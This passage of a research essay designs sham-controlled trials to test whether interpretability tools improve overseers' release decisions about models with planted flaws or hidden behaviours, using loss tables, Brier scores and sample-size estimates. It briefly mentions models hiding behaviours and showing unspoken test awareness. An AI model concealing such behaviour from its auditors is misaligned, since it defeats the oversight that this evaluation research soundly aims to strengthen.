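A sham must look like the tool's real output but contain no information from inside the model under review. Researchers could produce one by giving the same transcript to another model in the set and running the tool on that model's activations. The readings would still fit the text, so overseers would see no obvious mismatch. The sham readings might also draw attention to something useful in the transcript, as random highlights may have done for people judging hotel reviews. Comparing the tool with the sham would therefore measure what the reviewed model's internals add to the text.

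Researchers should choose the other model at random from both the flawed and the sound models. If they always chose a sound one, the sham would be more reassuring than the real tool and could make overseers more likely to approve release.

To make a sham version of an activation oracle, researchers should keep the same oracle and replace the activations. Using an oracle trained for a different model would be simpler, but that oracle could be better than the real one. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that oracles trained on a model with a secret word were worse at recovering that word than oracles trained on other models.

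For an SAE, the trial's designers might use a dictionary of random features for comparison. *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) cites evidence that random features often do as well as trained ones on several standard tests. A random dictionary applied to the real activations could therefore still be informative. The comparison would test whether training the SAE was worthwhile, not whether looking inside the model helps.

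*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) shows how much the choice of control can matter. The experiment tested whether a model's explanation of its answer used a hint that had influenced the answer. In one model, altering the activations along a direction associated with the hint had a large effect, clearly larger than that of a random direction with similar statistical properties. But a direction produced by the same procedure from scrambled labels reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect. The result would have looked convincing if the random direction had been the only control.

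Overseers would have to agree to a trial in which some readings might be shams. Knowing this could make them trust every reading less than they would at work, so the trial might understate both the tool's benefits and the false reassurance it gives. Researchers could check whether the sham was convincing by asking overseers, after the first few readings, which version they thought they had. Tanboga advises against relying on guesses made at the end of a trial, because when a treatment works, participants can tell they received it.

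### Decisions, losses and stated probabilities

For each model, the overseer would choose to release it, hold it back or investigate further. The researchers would fix the loss from each outcome before the trial, since the apparent benefit of explanations for fraud analysts disappeared under more realistic costs. The losses might look like this:

| Decision | Loss if the model is flawed | Loss if the model is sound |
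|---|---|---|
| Release | 10 | 0 |
| Hold | 0 | 5 |
| Investigate | 2 | 2 |

An investigation adds 2 units of loss and is thorough enough to settle whether the model is flawed. With these losses, an overseer should release a model if she thinks the risk that it is flawed is below 20%, hold it if the risk is above 60%, and investigate it otherwise. The difference in average loss between the groups measures how much the tool improved decisions in practice.

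Releasing a dangerous model in real life could be far more than twice as bad as holding back a sound one. But if a trial used such lopsided losses and half its models were flawed, sensible overseers would release almost nothing, and the researchers would learn little about the tool. The researchers should therefore also ask overseers for the probability that each model is flawed. They can use these probabilities to estimate what overseers would have done if the losses had been different or flaws had been rarer.

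The probabilities also show whether the tool makes overseers overconfident. A common measure is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the model is flawed and 0 if it is sound. Lower scores are better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. Here is an example with four models:

| Model | True state | Stated probability of a flaw, without the tool | Stated probability of a flaw, with the tool |
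|---|---|---|---|
| A | Flawed | 60% | 90% |
| B | Flawed | 40% | 10% |
| C | Sound | 40% | 10% |
| D | Sound | 20% | 10% |
| Brier score | | 0.18 | 0.21 |

If a probability above 50% counts as a verdict that the model is flawed, the overseer is right about three of the four models with or without the tool. The tool raises her average confidence in these verdicts from 65% to 90%. Her Brier score gets worse because she is now much surer of her wrong verdict that model B is sound.

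The Brier score also improves when someone gets better at telling flawed models from sound ones, so it does not measure calibration alone. To check calibration separately, researchers can group the judgements by stated probability and compare that probability with the share of models in each group that were flawed. Paying overseers according to their Brier scores would encourage honest answers, because the Brier score is a proper scoring rule. Guo and colleagues explain that under such a rule, nobody can expect a better score by misreporting what they believe.

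### The result that would answer yes

Suppose each group reviewed 100 models, half of them flawed, and the trial produced these invented results:

| Group | Flawed models released | Sound models held | Models investigated | Total loss | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary evidence | 4 | 3 | 49 | 153 | 70% |
| Sham tool | 7 | 6 | 30 | 160 | 79% |
| Real tool | 7 | 6 | 28 | 156 | 80% |

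Overseers with the tool are more confident, so they investigate fewer models. They save 42 units on investigations but lose an extra 45 through mistakes. The sham has nearly the same effect, which suggests that overseers feel surer because they have a reading, regardless of its content. If a trial large enough to rule out a useful benefit gave results like these, interpretability tools would have raised overseers' confidence without improving their decisions.

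People who want to use the tools now would expect lower losses in the tool group than in either of the others, especially for flaws that leave no sign in a transcript. Those who want to judge each tool by the decision it serves would expect the results to vary. To test this, the researchers would need several tools and several kinds of flaw, and would have to compare effect sizes directly. Tanboga warns that a significant effect in one subgroup but not in another does not show that the two effects differ.

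The closest existing experiment is in *Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026). Two language models estimated how far off each of 60 forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use would be. In all three conditions they saw the data behind the forecast, with either no written explanation, an explanation of that forecast, or a sham explanation written for a different one.

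| What the judge saw | Correct judgements | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 45.0% | 3.81 |
| Real explanation | 47.9% | 3.95 |
| Sham explanation | 45.8% | 3.90 |

Neither kind of explanation clearly improved accuracy. Real explanations raised confidence slightly, and the smaller rise with sham explanations was close to statistical significance. In another experiment, Lukassen and colleagues altered the data so that the forecasts became unreliable. The judges recognised 30% of these forecasts as unreliable when given no explanation, but only 15% when given one. This resembles the danger for overseers, though the judges were not human and this experiment had no sham explanations.

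A trial that finds no significant benefit does not necessarily show that a tool is useless. Tanboga gives the example of ORBITA, a sham-controlled trial of a procedure to open narrowed heart arteries. Patients who had the procedure could exercise for 16.6 seconds longer than those who had the sham, with a 95% confidence interval from 8.9 seconds less to 42.0 seconds more. The investigators designed the trial to detect a 30-second improvement, and the result could not rule one out. Researchers testing an interpretability tool should therefore decide beforehand how small a benefit would be too small to matter, and conclude that the tool does not meaningfully improve safety decisions only if the trial rules out any larger benefit.

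### How many reviews the trial would need

The smaller the effect researchers want to detect, the more reviews they need. If overseers succeed at a rate of p₁ in one group and p₂ in the other, a standard formula gives the number of judgements per group:

n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p̄ is the average of the two rates. The number 1.96 sets the significance level at 5%, and 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real.

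If overseers find 37% of flaws without a tool and 50% with one, close to the improvement from the third-best tool in AuditBench, each group would need about 228 independent judgements of flawed models to detect the difference. That would mean 456 reviews per group if half the models were sound. Detecting a rise from 75% to 80%, about what relevance patching achieved in *Pando*, would take about 1,094 judgements per group. Ruling out a five-point benefit when the true rate is 75% in both groups would take about 1,180 per group.

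Comparing the real tool with the sham could require even more judgements. If the sham raised success from 37% to 46% and the real tool raised it to 50%, detecting the difference between them would take about 2,450 judgements per group.

These figures assume independent judgements, but one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. A careful overseer will do well on most models and a careless one badly, so 12 reviews by one person reveal less than one review each by 12 people. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the required number by a design effect:

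design effect = 1 + (reviews per person − 1) × correlation

With 12 reviews per person and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the design effect is 2.1. The trial would then need about 479 judgements of flawed models per group instead of 228, or 40 people judging 12 each. If each person also reviewed 12 sound models and every review took two hours, each group would need 1,920 hours.

The same applies to repeated judgements of one model. AuditBench's 896 results for each set of tools covered only 14 hidden behaviours. Lukassen and colleagues collected 600 judgements about the same 60 forecasts and used a mixed-effects model, which estimates how much results vary between forecasts and allows for this variation. A trial of overseers would need to allow for variation between overseers and between the models they judge.

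AI agents could carry out thousands of reviews cheaply, but they might recognise flaws from published research. For *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to work out what parts of a model do. The agent seemed to match human experts, but Opus 4.1 showed signs of having memorised the published answer to at least one task and could guess others from superficial clues. Researchers would therefore need to use unpublished flaws. They would also need some human overseers, since a tool may not affect an agent's stated confidence the way it affects a person's.

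A pilot could reveal practical problems before anyone pays for a full trial. Before their pilot trial of the pulmonary artery catheter, Perry and colleagues decided that a full trial would be feasible only if at least 80% of patients received the device they were assigned. A pilot with overseers could test whether the sham is convincing and whether people with ordinary evidence miss enough flaws to leave room for improvement. It would be too small to show whether the tool works.

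### Cheaper designs

Researchers could need far fewer reviews if they asked each overseer for a decision and a probability before revealing the tool's reading, and again afterwards, so that each overseer's answers could be compared with her own earlier ones. Suppose seeing the reading corrects 12% of decisions and spoils another 4%, so that the share of correct decisions rises from 50% to 58%. About 194 independent reviews would be enough to detect this, whereas a trial with two separate groups would need about 610 in each.

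In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) used this method with 27 people solving visual puzzles. Participants answered alone, then saw an AI's answer, and then an explanation of it.

| Stage | Correct answers | Average confidence, from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

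The AI's answer made people more accurate but no more confident, while the explanation made them more confident but no more accurate. But everyone saw an explanation at the last stage, so people may have become more confident partly because they had another chance to think. A trial could avoid this problem by randomly assigning overseers to get a real reading, a sham reading or just a second look at the transcript. Cohen and colleagues also found that, on logic questions from a law school admission test, people who saw an AI's answer with its explanation were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only the answer. Since explanations can help with some tasks and not others, the trial's tasks should resemble the decisions that overseers actually make.

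Developers could also record predictions during real reviews, without planting flaws. Before using a tool, reviewers would write down their provisional decision, what reading would change it, and how likely they thought certain later events were. They would update these answers after seeing the readings. The events would have to be checkable, such as whether staff report a particular kind of misbehaviour within three months, or whether editing a prompt stops an odd behaviour. The developer could then compare the Brier scores of the predictions made before and after the readings. If Anthropic had kept such a record for Mythos Preview, it would also have shown what rate of unspoken test awareness the company would have considered too high.

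An even simpler step is to mark which evidence came only from the tool. In a fact-checking experiment, *Show me the evidence* (2026) had participants either accept an AI's verdict or do more research, then indicate which sources they had based each decision on. Overseers could do the same, but people do not always know what influenced them, so a second reviewer could judge the same file with the tool-only evidence removed. If reviewers reached the same decisions with and without that evidence over many files, the tool was probably making little difference.

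Another design saves money when checking whether a verdict was right is expensive. Hooper, Díaz-Ordaz and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing diagnostic tests and biomarkers*, discuss giving every patient both tests, then randomising and following up only those whose results disagree. Where the two tests would lead to the same treatment, the choice between them makes no difference to the patient. Similarly, a developer could have two reviewers judge the same 100 cases of a model's behaviour, one with the tool and one without. If they agreed on 85, the developer would need to pay for a thorough investigation of only the other 15 to learn which reviewer made better decisions.

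### Objections to the trial

Planted flaws are only a substitute for natural ones. Researchers could reduce this problem by planting flaws in many ways, as Szablewski and colleagues recommend, and by adding natural behaviours like those in CHIVE. *Would this change your answer?* defends such substitutes, arguing that researchers can test the tools only on questions with known answers, and that failure on those is a bad sign for harder questions.

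A successful result would not automatically apply in other settings. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that a successful medical trial of an AI system supports using only the combination of model, clinicians and working methods that the researchers tested. Such a trial also does not show that the system's explanations were correct. Similarly, a trial might show that overseers make better decisions with NLAs even though many of the NLAs' descriptions are false.

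The researchers would have to test one fixed version of a tool, and developers may object that the tool will have improved by the time the trial ends. But the researchers could keep the flawed models and repeat the trial with the next version. With AI agents as overseers, each repeat might take weeks. If the agents had changed, the group with ordinary evidence would have to repeat its reviews too. Otherwise, better agents could make the new tool look better than it was. Each version would also have to be tested on some flaws that its developers had never seen. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues refined their tools on 12 of the 56 models, and each further round of refinement on the same models would make the results less reliable.

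Real releases are too few for a trial of their own. A developer with ten major releases a year would need more than 45 years to collect 228 in each of two groups, even if every model were flawed. Developers could instead randomise access to the tool for smaller, much more common decisions, such as whether to investigate a training transcript. For a major release, two panels could review the same model, one with the tool and one without, and record their verdicts before sharing their findings. The final decision could still use all the evidence, so nobody would have to ignore a warning for the trial.

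No trial could use catastrophes as its outcome. Releasing a dangerous model to see what happened would be wrong, and even after 300 releases without a catastrophe, the true risk could still be as high as about 1% per release. A tool that lowered losses in a trial would have improved overseers' decisions about known flaws, but developers would still need other evidence to argue that it made a catastrophe less likely.
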